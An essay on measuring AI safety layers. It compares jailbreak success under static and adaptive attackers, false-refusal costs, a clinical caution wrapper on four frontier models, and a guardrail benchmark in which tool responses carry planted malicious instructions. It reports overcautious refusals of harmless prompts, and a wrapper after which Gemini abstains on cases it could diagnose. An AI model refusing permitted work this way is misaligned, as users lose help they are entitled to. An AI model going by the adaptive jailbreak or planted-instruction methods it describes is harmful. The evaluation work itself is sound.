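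The static test can also mislead a developer who is choosing a defence. On Llama, spotlighting and the reminder looked equally good with fixed prompts, at 7.0% and 8.0%, but with ten attempts the figures rose to 31.3% and 16.3%. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a persistent attacker can argue a model out of treating a message only as data, while a plain safety obligation leaves less to argue with. That sounds plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because on Qwen the two defences remained statistically indistinguishable under the same attacker.

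Most of the rise seems to come from having more attempts rather than from learning from the replies. On a sample of 100 goals, an attacker who couldn't see the replies beat guarded Qwen on 41, compared with 48 for one who could and 11 in the static test. The gap between 41 and 48 could be chance. Repeating the normal adaptive run with a new random seed again gave 48, but about a quarter of the goals changed outcome. One adaptive run may therefore give a fairly stable success rate without reliably showing which goals are vulnerable.

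When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed them once against Llama behind the same defence, only 7% worked. A developer might save money by finding attacks that work on a frontier model and reusing them against a guarded product, but the product will probably look robust simply because nobody wrote those attacks for it. Lee and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they replayed recorded attacks in their simulated control room. With adaptive attacks, it is probably fairer to test both systems with the same attacker and the same number of attempts than with the same prompts.

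Ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model is also a modest attack. The attacker could learn which defence it faced only from the replies. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses a tougher standard. Every number it reports comes from an attacker that knew the defence, except for one defence that the evaluators lacked the resources to attack this way, and they flagged the exception. Bayoumi and colleagues describe their own adaptive rates as lower bounds, which seems right.

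### Which model did the layer help more?

The four cells also allow a comparison of the layer effects themselves. All the figures in this table are calculations from the published rates.

| Reduction from the layered defence | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Static, absolute | 24.3 points | 17.7 points |
| Static, relative | 71% | 82% |
| Adaptive, absolute | 29.3 points | 36.0 points |
| Adaptive, relative | 39% | 75% |

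In the static test, the layer reduced the attack success rate by more percentage points on Qwen, but by a larger proportion on Llama. The absolute reduction on Llama could not have matched Qwen's 24.3 points, because only 21.7% of attacks succeeded on Llama without the layer. When the starting rate is that low, though, a few attacks either way make a large difference to the relative reduction.

The reduction in percentage points is probably more useful for deciding where to install the layer first, because it measures how many attacks the layer prevents. The relative reduction might be better for predicting how the layer would do on a third model, although 71% and 82% on two models isn't much to extrapolate from. The static data don't really settle which model the layer helped more on either measure. The absolute reductions differ by 6.6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8, and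 the difference between the relative reductions is also within the range of chance.

Llama does better on both measures under adaptive attack, and the relative difference is far too large to be chance. Bayoumi and colleagues point to the output check as the reason. The model judges its own output, so the check can only be as good as the model's ability to recognise harm. If they are right, a stronger base model would benefit more from this layer but also need it less, and results on a weak model would be a poor guide to the layer's value on a strong one.

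### Benchmarks with nothing left to remove

Besides HarmBench, Bayoumi and colleagues tested the undefended models on two other sets of goals, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They dropped both because the attack success rates were already 0.7% and 2.2%. This creates a floor effect, where the starting rate is so close to zero that a good layer and a useless one produce nearly the same score.

In 500 prompts, a rate of 0.7% amounts to three or four successful attacks. Even if a layer stopped all four and let no new ones through, the exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125, so the evaluator couldn't rule out chance. Phan and colleagues kept AdvBench, and their results show the problem. The same defence lowered plain Llama's rate by 71.6 points on HEx-PHI but by only 0.3 points on AdvBench, where the rate had started at 0.8% (calculated).

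Dropping the two sets was reasonable, since the aim was to measure what a layer adds. But the 34.0% and 21.7% figures come from goals that the evaluators kept because the models had trouble with them. As long as both arms face the same goals, the comparison fairly measures the layer's effect on those goals, but not the effect a customer would see on an average harmful request.

The same decision is riskier in a comparison with a frontier model, because the frontier model often has almost no failures on some benchmarks. A developer who drops those benchmarks as uninformative keeps the ones where the frontier model does badly. Choosing goals by the comparator's failures biases the headline result towards the guarded product, even if the developer doesn't intend this. Choosing them in advance, or by a third model's failures, would avoid the bias.

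A guarded model may also match a frontier model's low rate of harmful responses to direct requests but do much worse against jailbreaks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models, on a wide range of risks. Nearly all did well on basic content safety, but the rankings changed substantially when the evaluators added five jailbreak methods. The Llama models' rates of harmful responses rose several-fold or more, while the Claude models' rates held steady and in some cases fell.

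### What each part of the layer contributed

Bayoumi and colleagues separated the effect of the hardening from that of the output check. Whenever the check replaced an answer with a refusal, they saved the original answer and had the judge score it. This shows what the system would have released with hardening alone in the same run, so random differences between runs can't affect the comparison. The static rate with hardening alone was 18.3% on Qwen and 6.0% on Llama.

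They conclude that almost all of the layered defence's advantage comes from the output check. That is true of its advantage over a single input defence: on Qwen, spotlighting alone gives 20.3%, hardening gives 18.3%, and the check lowers this to 9.7%. Compared with no defence, however, most of the reduction comes from hardening, which removed 15.7 points on each model, while the check removed a further 8.6 points on Qwen and 2.0 on Llama (calculated). Hardening therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction on Qwen and nearly nine-tenths on Llama. These shares also depend on the order of the defences, because the check is credited only for catching harmful answers that hardening let through, and it might have caught many of the others too.

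On Qwen, combining two prompt-based defences gained only about two points over the better one alone. Such combinations can even weaken a defence. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added example exchanges to two kinds of safety prompt. The examples improved prompts that cast the model as a safe assistant by up to 4.5%, but weakened prompts that set safe answering as a task by up to 21.2%.

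Another possible explanation for Llama's results, which the study can't rule out, is that changing the prompt lowers the rate even when the defence has nothing to act on. The static test included some defences meant for attacks hidden in documents, such as one that pretends to delete the message and then repeats it. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that these have nothing to act on when the whole message is the attack, and say that they did nothing. That's right for Qwen, where the pretend deletion left the rate unchanged at 34.0%, but on Llama it lowered the rate from 21.7% to 12.3%. All eight defences that only changed Llama's prompt lowered its rate, by 5.4 to 14.7 points (calculated).

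Perhaps Llama refuses more often when a harmful request arrives in an unusual form. If so, part of the 17.7-point layer effect on Llama has little to do with the hardening's content. This could be tested with a control prompt that has similar markers and a note of similar length about something unrelated to safety. The pretend deletion is a crude substitute for such a control, but taken at face value it would account for about half of the effect on Llama and none of the effect on Qwen.

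### The price in false refusals

The layer raised the false refusal rate on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. These prompts are borderline, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

Bayoumi and colleagues nevertheless write that the layer doesn't achieve its protection by refusing more. They point out that refusals of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts barely rose, from 88.5% to 90.0% on Qwen and from 96.5% to 98.0% on Llama. But those rates were already close to 100%, so they had little room to rise. The layer's only clear effect on XSTest was that the models refused more harmless requests, and its benefit shows up only on HarmBench. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports results for a safety prompt on a model that had more room to improve. The model's refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its false refusals from 13.2% to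 24.0%. A version of the model trained for safer refusals had false-refusal rates of only 3.6% to 9.2%, so an increase this large isn't inevitable.

The false refusals also affect how to read the original headline result. Guarded Qwen has 55% fewer successful attacks than plain Llama in the static test, but about two and a half times as many false refusals (calculated). Llama with the safety reminder is a closer match, with false refusals of 22.8% against guarded Qwen's 19.6%. These two systems also perform about the same on fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker succeeds 16.3% of the time against Llama with the reminder and 45.0% of the time against guarded Qwen.

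Bayoumi and colleagues compare defences by dividing the fall in attack success by the rise in false refusals. On Qwen under adaptive attack, attack success falls by 11.7 points for each extra point of false refusals with the reminder, 6.3 with spotlighting and 2.9 with the full layer. They conclude that greater robustness brings disproportionately more false refusals.

The idea is useful, but the 11.7 rests on only three extra false refusals. The reminder raised Qwen's count from 24 prompts to 27, and three more would have halved the ratio. The pattern doesn't appear on Llama, where the same calculation gives 2.1 points for the reminder, 2.9 for spotlighting and 2.0 for the full layer. For a developer who already uses spotlighting on Qwen, the effect of moving to the full layer is more relevant. That step lowers attack success by about 1.6 points per added point of false refusals (calculated),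 a good deal less than the 2.9.

It also matters which part of the layer causes the false refusals. The output check produced 16 of guarded Qwen's 49 and 4 of guarded Llama's 64. Bayoumi and colleagues infer that hardening carries most of the cost. This leaves out the refusals that the models would have made anyway. Subtracting the check's refusals from the total gives the number with hardening alone:

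| | Qwen, static ASR | Qwen, harmless prompts refused | Llama, static ASR | Llama, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 24 of 250 | 21.7% | 20 of 250 |
| Hardening only | 18.3% | 33 (calculated) | 6.0% | 60 (calculated) |
| Hardening and check | 9.7% | 49 | 4.0% | 64 |

The inference holds on Llama, where hardening added 40 false refusals and the check added 4. On Qwen, the check added more, with 16 against 9 from hardening. For each point of false refusals added on Qwen, hardening lowered static attack success by about 4.4 points and the check by about 1.3. A developer who wants fewer false refusals might therefore drop the check on Qwen and reword the hardening on Llama. Dropping the check might be a mistake under adaptive attack, though, because nobody has measured hardening alone under those conditions.

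Other evidence suggests that these drawbacks vary a lot with the model and the details of the defence. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six small open models. A safety reminder raised outright refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 4.8% to 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B but lowered them from 8.0% to 2.4% on Qwen2-7B, an older relative of the Qwen model above. In both studies, the reminder was much worse for Llama's users than for Qwen's. A self-check on the model's output, similar to the one in the layered defence, raised these refusals to 19.2% on Llama and 21.6% on Qwen2. It barely changed the share of unsafe requests that got through, which stayed at 7.5% on Llama and fell from 15% to 14% on Qwen2.

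Zhang and colleagues also measured ordinary task performance, which the HarmBench study didn't. With the safety reminder, Llama's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 48%, while Qwen2's fell only from 80% to 75%. So the reminder that eliminated guarded Qwen's lead may also have made Llama a noticeably worse assistant, which neither attack success rates nor XSTest would have shown.

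## One safety wrapper on four frontier models

The HarmBench study compared two small models from 2024. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a crossed design to test four leading commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.3. Each model answered 300 clinical questions twice, once with a two-sentence standard prompt asking for an accurate and safe answer, and once with a longer prompt that Afrasyab calls a wrapper. This gives 1,200 pairs of answers, and within each pair only the prompt differs.

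The questions come from three public collections. Afrasyab removed details such as test results from many of the questions, so that the right response was often to say that more information was needed. The wrapper instructs the model to list the evidence it has and the evidence it lacks, judge whether it has enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment recommendation if it doesn't.

The study measures unsafe overconfidence instead of attack success. An answer fails if it gives a definite diagnosis, treatment or plan on insufficient or contradictory information, without making the uncertainty clear and asking for what is missing. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged the answers. No one attacked the models, so the results aren't evidence about jailbreaks. But the same arithmetic applies, because each answer either fails or doesn't, and the models fail at different rates without the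 added layer. A model can also make the equivalent of a false refusal by declining to diagnose a case that contains all the information it needs.

| Model | Standard prompt | With wrapper | Absolute reduction (95% interval) | Relative reduction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 points (37.0–49.0) | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 points (24.0–36.3) | 37% |
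| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 points (13.3–25.3) | 42% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 points (2.0–10.7) | 53% |
| All four | 49.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 points (21.8–27.7) | 50% |

### Four comparators for wrapped Claude

A developer selling Claude with the wrapper has a product with a 15.3% failure rate, but the percentage improvement it can advertise depends on which model it uses for comparison. Every figure in this table except the comparators' own rates is calculated, and the intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent.

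| Comparator, standard prompt | Its rate | Wrapped Claude's difference | Layer effect | Base-model gap | Headline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 58.3% | −43.0 | −43.0 | 0 | 74% fewer (65–80%) |
| Gemini | 80.7% | −65.3 | −43.0 | −22.3 | 81% fewer (75–86%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | −31.0 | −43.0 | +12.0 | 67% fewer (56–75%) |
| Grok | 12.0% | +3.3 | −43.0 | +46.3 | 28% more (15% fewer to 92% more) |

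The wrapper's effect is the same in every row, so the headline result varies only with the base-model gap. That gap adds to the wrapper's effect against Gemini and cancels it completely against Grok, although the 3.3 points remaining against Grok could easily be chance.

Wrapped Grok has 93% fewer failures than Gemini with the standard prompt, the largest reduction available from these data. But the wrapper accounts for only 6.3 of the 75.0 points between them, and Grok without it already has 85% fewer failures than Gemini. A developer selling wrapped Grok could therefore advertise the largest reduction even though the wrapper made the least difference on Grok. At the other extreme, wrapped Gemini has 322% more failures than plain Grok (all calculated).

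### Averaging the percentages

A developer with several comparators may want to combine the comparisons into one number. Wrapped Claude's results against the other three models are 81% fewer, 67% fewer and, for Grok, 28% more, which average to 40% fewer. Leaving out Grok changes the average to 74% fewer. Averaging the three comparators' rates first and comparing wrapped Claude with that average gives 67% fewer.

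The average of the percentages is unreliable because each one has a different denominator. A reduction can't exceed 100%, but an increase has no limit, so the model with the lowest failure rate can largely determine the average. If Grok's rate had been 2% instead of 12%, wrapped Claude would have had 667% more failures than Grok, and the average would have changed from 40% fewer failures to 173% more. Comparing wrapped Claude with the average rate of the three models would still have given 64% fewer failures.

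The result can also depend on which system serves as the reference. Suppose system A fails on 10% of one benchmark and 40% of another, while system B fails on 20% of each. A's rates are 50% and 200% of B's, which average to 125%, so A looks 25% worse. But B's rates are 200% and 50% of A's, so by the same method B looks 25% worse. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article on summarising computer benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean for averaging ratios like these. Here it gives 100% whichever system is the reference.

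Wrapped Claude has 57% fewer failures than the geometric mean of the other three models. That figure is consistent but hard to act on, because customers choose between particular products rather than an average of Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Grok. It also still changes when the developer adds or drops a comparator, and it can't be computed if any comparator has no failures.

### Picking the comparator afterwards

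In Afrasyab's data, the models differ so much that the choice of comparator matters far more than chance. But choosing the comparator after seeing the results can create an apparent improvement even when all the systems are equally good. Suppose a guarded product and five frontier models each have a long-run failure rate of 20%, and each is tested on 100 prompts. The highest failure rate measured among the five models will typically be about 25%. A developer who compares the product with that model can expect to report about 19% fewer failures (calculated, treating the scores as independent).

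This can happen even when the developer is honest. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), developers typically choose which models to compare theirs against, unless one model is the obvious leader, and usually re-run those models themselves. The paper cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than conventional methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the conventional methods performed.

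The same problem arises when the comparator is fixed but the developer tries many versions of the product. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one public leaderboard and then released the best. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 variants offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. Yang and Chen estimate that the 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries. A lead would then have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to pass a one-sided 5% test, instead of the usual 1.6 (calculated).

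For readers who don't know how many versions a developer tried, Yang and Chen ask how many there could have been before the lead stopped being convincing. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models on a popular leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even if each developer had tried only one version. Neighbours on a leaderboard are close by definition, so the lead between a guarded product and one frontier model may well be larger. However, their correction doesn't cover developers who keep rewriting the product in response to benchmark scores, as people often do with safety prompts. These developers should tune the prompt on one set of questions and report results on another.

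In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested governance prompts on agents doing healthcare paperwork. For several models, their summary chart shows the result from the best-scoring prompt, and they label it as such. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 28% of the tasks with its best-scoring prompt, 20% with no governance prompt and 16% with the main one. The chart therefore shows an improvement, although the main prompt led to a slight decline. With 25 tasks, these rates amount to 7, 5 and 4 successes, so the differences could all be chance.

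A single comparator can cause further trouble when a judge compares answers side by side instead of scoring each separately. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models by how well each did against a single opponent, using every model as the opponent in turn. They then measured how well each ranking agreed with the one from all pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The results ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst opponent. On about two-thirds of the prompts it beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

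Failure rates don't have quite this problem. Each system gets its own rate, so changing the comparator changes all the percentages but not the order of the guarded products. A very weak comparator is still uninformative. All four wrapped models beat plain Gemini, but so do the other three models without the wrapper.

### What a developer should report

The comparison with the same model has to come first because it is the only one in the table above that isolates the wrapper's effect. Its baseline should use a prompt that customers might already have in place. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) illustrates why, using prompts that ask models to reason step by step. In its example, a team can use such reasoning on only a third of its models and wants to choose the ones that gain most. Without it, the team would have simply asked its models for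 the final answer. If the team instead measured the gains against a baseline that forced an answer, its choice lost an extra 13 points of accuracy per chosen model on one mathematics benchmark and 3 points on a general reasoning one.

Safety scores can depend just as heavily on the prompt. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use varied by 57 percentage points between system prompts, and Claude's by 21. A guardrail layer tested on GPT-5.2 with the prompt that gave the lowest score would seem to improve safety much more than it would for a customer who already had a good prompt.

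The developer should then show every comparator tested, including any that beat the product, and should name them before running the test. A good comparator is whatever the customer would otherwise buy. With several comparators, the significance threshold depends on the claim. If the claim is that the product beats every comparator, each comparison can use the ordinary 5% threshold, because one failed comparison is enough to reject the claim. Wrapped Claude doesn't support this claim because of Grok. If the claim is that the product beats at least one comparator, the developer has to correct for the number of comparisons.

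Finally, each rate needs an interval. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards institute warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately. None of this takes much space. For wrapped Claude, a full report could read as follows, with calculated intervals:

Claude failed on 15.3% of questions with the wrapper (95% interval 12–20%) and 58.3% with a standard prompt (53–64%). With the standard prompt, Gemini failed on 80.7% (76–85%), GPT-5.5 on 46.3% (41–52%) and Grok on 12.0% (9–16%).

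This has no percentage improvement in it, and a reader who wants one can calculate it.

### How much the effect varies between models

The reduction measured on one model doesn't transfer to another. The wrapper cut Claude's rate by 74%. The same relative cut would have brought Gemini's rate from 80.7% to about 21%, but it fell only to 50.7%. Claude's rate fell by 43 points, which would be impossible for Grok because its rate started at only 12%. Afrasyab also tested whether the wrapper's effect was the same for all four models after accounting for their different starting rates, and firmly rejected this. The pooled reduction of 24.7 points is perhaps close to the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which are about five points either side of it, but not to those for Claude or Grok.

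The wrapper helped every model in that study, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found effects in both directions. Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether models refuse the right requests. One of the added layers was a critic, in which the same model, with a different prompt, reviewed each answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the original model could then revise it. Across all six models, the critic lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, an effect Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. But the share rose by 3.8 points for Llama 4 and fell by 3.9 points for both GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2. With about 2,500 answers per model in each condition, the margin of error for these changes is roughly 2.5 points (calculated), so they probably aren't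 noise.

The same study found a more extreme case with a scaffold that splits each question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model. Its average effect on the flattery benchmark was only +0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better on the same questions. This may be partly because most of the copies never saw the multiple-choice options, so the scaffold changed the test as well as the system. The result is therefore weaker evidence about safety, but it is still a good reason to distrust an average close to zero.

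Johnson and Naimi found a similar pattern with a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters, although they measured task success rather than safety. On requests for insurers' approval of treatment, Opus 4.8 went from 6 to 10 successes out of 25, while GPT-5.6 stayed at 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 both went from 3 to 8. But on the insurer's side of the same work, Gemini's average score fell by 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1.

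The paper suggests that governance helps models with spare capacity and hinders those that are already struggling. This fits its results for small open models, which gained little or nothing from the full procedure. The explanation is less convincing for frontier models because it doesn't account for GPT-5.6 gaining nothing, which the paper instead attributes to a difference in the models' dispositions. The samples are also too small to support much theory. For Gemini and Kimi, five tasks changed from failure to success and none changed from success to failure. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, but the two-sided value is 0.0625 (calculated), and a two-sided test is more appropriate because the procedure sometimes does harm.

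### Control prompts with the same headings

The same-model comparison shows the effect of adding the whole wrapper, but not which part of it matters. The wrapper makes a model organise its answer under four headings (evidence present, evidence missing, sufficiency judgement and answer) and tells it to hold back when the evidence is insufficient. The headings alone might make a model more careful, or make its answers look more careful to the judge.

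Afrasyab separated these with two control prompts, both of which use the wrapper's four headings. The neutral prompt asks the model to state whether the information is sufficient and then answer, without telling it to hold back or to commit. The other tells it to commit to a definite answer. All four models answered 120 of the questions with each prompt, for 480 answers per prompt.

| Prompt | Four headings | Instruction | Unsafe overconfidence |
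|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
| Neutral control | Yes | State sufficiency, then answer | 37.7% |
| Wrapper | Yes | Hold back if evidence is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Forced commitment | Yes | Give a definite answer | 79.8% |

The full effect on these questions is 23.8 points. Of this, 9.0 points (95% interval 6.2–11.8) come from the structure, measured as the change from the standard prompt to the neutral control. The other 14.8 (11.6–17.8) come from adding the instruction to hold back. Without the neutral control, the instruction would have appeared to cause all 23.8.

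The table also shows how much the percentage reduction can depend on the baseline prompt, even with the same models. The wrapper's failure rate is 39% lower than the neutral control's, 51% lower than the standard prompt's and 71% lower than the forced-commitment prompt's (calculated). The forced-commitment prompt would not be an honest baseline, but many real system prompts do tell a model to be direct and decisive.

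The forced-commitment prompt helps test whether the judge is biased. If the judge simply rewarded the headings, answers with that prompt should have scored well, but they scored worst. The judge could still be rewarding cautious wording, and Afrasyab acknowledges that a bias that differs between prompts could distort the split.

The 9.0 and 14.8 also depend on the order of the steps. The study didn't test the instruction to hold back without the structure, so it can't show what the instruction would achieve alone. In a separate test on 80 questions with Claude and GPT-5.5, the original wrapper reduced unsafe overconfidence by 29.4 points, and two rewordings, one of them in plain prose without headings, reduced it by 29.4 and 28.1 points. The headings are therefore probably unnecessary once the model has been told to hold back. The neutral control may have helped because it made the models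 think about missing evidence, in which case it wasn't fully neutral.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of prompts that help models repair their own code, uses a stricter definition of a placebo. Its placebo keeps the prompt's scaffold but removes the relevant content or pairs it with the wrong task. A clinical version might keep four headings of similar length but use questions unrelated to whether the evidence is sufficient.

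A strict placebo can remove nearly all of an apparent effect. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a system that warns an AI agent when one of its tools has silently failed. Two models attempted 57 workflows each. They completed 26 of the 114 attempts with no warnings and 33 with warnings at the right moments (calculated from the published counts and differences). As a placebo, the agents got the same warning slightly late, attached to a later result that had nothing wrong with it, and they completed 32. Correct timing therefore added only one completed workflow, or 0.88 percentage points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). The interval leaves room for a useful effect, but most of the apparent benefit could come from any reminder to be careful. Warning the agents after every tool call helped more, raising completions by 14 points on one model and 21 on the other.

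Shorter prompts are also worth testing. On the open model Qwen3.6, Johnson and Naimi compared their long governance procedure with one sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved. The agent completed 2 of 20 tasks with neither, 1 with the procedure and 4 with the sentence. These numbers are far too small to show that the sentence works better than the procedure, but a developer selling the procedure would need to show that it doesn't.

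### A second judge and three clinicians

Afrasyab had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 score the same answers with the same rubric. Under Sonnet's scores, the average reduction from the wrapper was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. The two judges agreed on only 67% of answers. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet labeled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

The doctors mostly agreed with Sonnet. In a sample of 120 answers, at least two of three doctors rated 6.7% unsafe, whereas GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%. Two doctors also reviewed answers on which the judges disagreed, and they agreed with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could assess. Afrasyab excluded a third doctor's ratings for that set because they gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers. In a further sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that the doctors found unsafe, which suggests that it rarely misses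 one, though six is a very small number.

Even without the clinicians, there was a sign that the automated scores might be unreliable. Some of the questions were complete diagnostic cases, for which a definite diagnosis should usually be fine, but GPT-5.4-nano marked 64.0% of the standard-prompt answers to them as unsafely overconfident. Evaluators can add this kind of check with little extra work by including questions on which the failure they are looking for should rarely occur. NAAIMES recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which would also have exposed the problem.

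If the sample of 120 resembled the whole test and drew equally on both prompts, the standard prompt's true failure rate couldn't be much above 13%, so no wrapper could lower it by 24.7 points (calculated). This ceiling is rough because the doctors' 6.7% is based on only eight answers and the sample wasn't random, but it suggests that the published absolute reduction is much too large.

Afrasyab concludes that the primary judge is trustworthy for direction and ranking, though not for exact rates. The direction seems right, since both judges found that the wrapper helped overall. The ranking is more doubtful, because the gap between the judges varied so much by model. Across all the answers that both judges scored, the failure rate GPT-5.4-nano reported was 54 points higher than Sonnet's for Gemini and about 5 points higher for Grok. If the same differences applied with the standard prompt,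 around 49 of the 69 points between plain Gemini and plain Grok would come from the judge (calculated). The headline result of 81% fewer failures than Gemini relies on Gemini's inflated rate. A same-model comparison is still subject to judge error, as the drop to 13.1 points shows, but it avoids comparing models that the judge treats differently.

### Lost diagnoses

Afrasyab tested the wrapper on 330 complete cases with a known diagnosis to measure the downside of its caution. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% of cases with the standard prompt to 50.3% with the wrapper, while abstentions or deferrals rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

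| Model | Fall in unsafe overconfidence | Fall in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 points | 7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 points | 2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 points | 58 points |

The overall fall of 30 points is another average that describes none of the models. The four models' falls average only about 19 points, so Gemini must have supplied at least four in ten of the cases (calculated). With a different mix of models, the overall fall would be much smaller with the same wrapper.

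Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%. Afrasyab describes Gemini's safety gain as small, but it was the second largest by the primary judge's scores. The description might be fair by the scores from Sonnet, which rated far fewer of Gemini's answers unsafe before the wrapper was added. Either way, a clinic that uses Gemini would be unwise to add this wrapper. The wrapper looks worthwhile for Claude and possibly for GPT-5.5, but for Grok the drop in correct diagnoses is larger than the drop in overconfident answers. However, the two columns come from different sets of questions, and one dangerous answer may matter more than several missed diagnoses.

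A single language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the diagnoses, and no clinician checked them. The judge would have to be wrong extraordinarily often to account for Gemini's collapse, especially since Gemini's abstentions also rose from 18% to 82%. The other three models differ so little that a better judge might rank them differently.

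## Safety instructions and guardrails across six agent models

Afrasyab's wrapper was just a prompt. Many guardrail products combine safety instructions in the system prompt with separate checks that run while the model works. If a developer turns on both and compares the result with a frontier model that has an empty prompt, the improvement includes the effect of the instructions, but the developer may credit all of it to the checks.

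In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts separately on six models. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in which an AI agent does office work, such as listing a customer's recent orders, by calling software tools that return prepared responses. In 398 scenarios, the tools work normally. In the other 182, the evaluators altered a tool's response so that it had an error, missing data, far too much data, several matches where the agent expected one, or a planted malicious instruction. Only the planted instructions are attacks in the sense used so far.

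An agent passes a scenario if it makes the right tool calls in the right order and its final answer is correct. The score is the percentage of scenarios passed. It mostly measures whether the agent does its job properly, and it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

### What each intervention added

The first intervention added safety instructions to the plain agent's system prompt, which already described its job. The second added a guardrail that inspects each tool call before it runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performs three checks, for invalid or missing arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and up to two more tries. If those also fail, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

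| Model | Gain from instructions | Gain from guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 points | +5.7 points (calculated) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 points | +2.9 points (calculated) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 points | +2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 points | +7.7 points |

Naik and colleagues show the gains for the other two models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B, only in a chart. They report that the guardrail beat the safety instructions on all six models.

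Naik and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A difference of 0.3 or 0.4 points is about two of the 580 scenarios, too few to rule out chance. DeepSeek's 5.5 points is about 32 scenarios, which would be statistically significant unless the outcome changed, for better or worse, in roughly 250 or more scenarios (calculated). So the instructions probably helped DeepSeek and had no detectable effect on the three leading commercial models. They suggest that stronger models have already absorbed this kind of advice. A lack of room for improvement can't be the reason, because GPT-5.2 Pro failed about 29% of the scenarios without the instructions.

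The paper also reports that, with the guardrail on, Claude Opus 4.5 still passed 427 of the 429 tasks it had passed without it, and passed 30 of the 151 it had failed. The net gain is 28 tasks, or 4.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 6.7 (calculated). This is a little less than the 5.7 points in the table, perhaps because the main scores weight the six kinds of office work equally, regardless of how many tasks each has.

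Luck probably explains few of the 30 recoveries. Rerunning the plain agent should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, but the guarded agent lost only two passes. However, the count of lost passes doesn't show how often the guardrail flagged a correct call that the agent then got through on a second try, which would add delay and expense.

It is also unclear how much of the gain has to do with safety. None of the three checks looks specifically for planted instructions, although the check for unnecessary calls might catch an action they trigger. Naik and colleagues don't report the guardrail's results separately for the altered scenarios.

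### How the layer gets credit for the prompt

Suppose a developer sells DeepSeek with both the instructions and the guardrail and compares it with plain Claude Opus 4.5. On LlamaIndex, the agent software into which Naik and colleagues built the guardrail, plain DeepSeek passed 64.2% of scenarios and plain Opus 73.7%. Nobody tested the two interventions together, but if their gains simply added up, DeepSeek would reach 77.4% and beat Opus by 3.7 points. The lead has three components (all calculated):

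$$77.4-73.7=(77.4-69.7)+(69.7-64.2)+(64.2-73.7)$$

$$3.7=7.7+5.5-9.5$$

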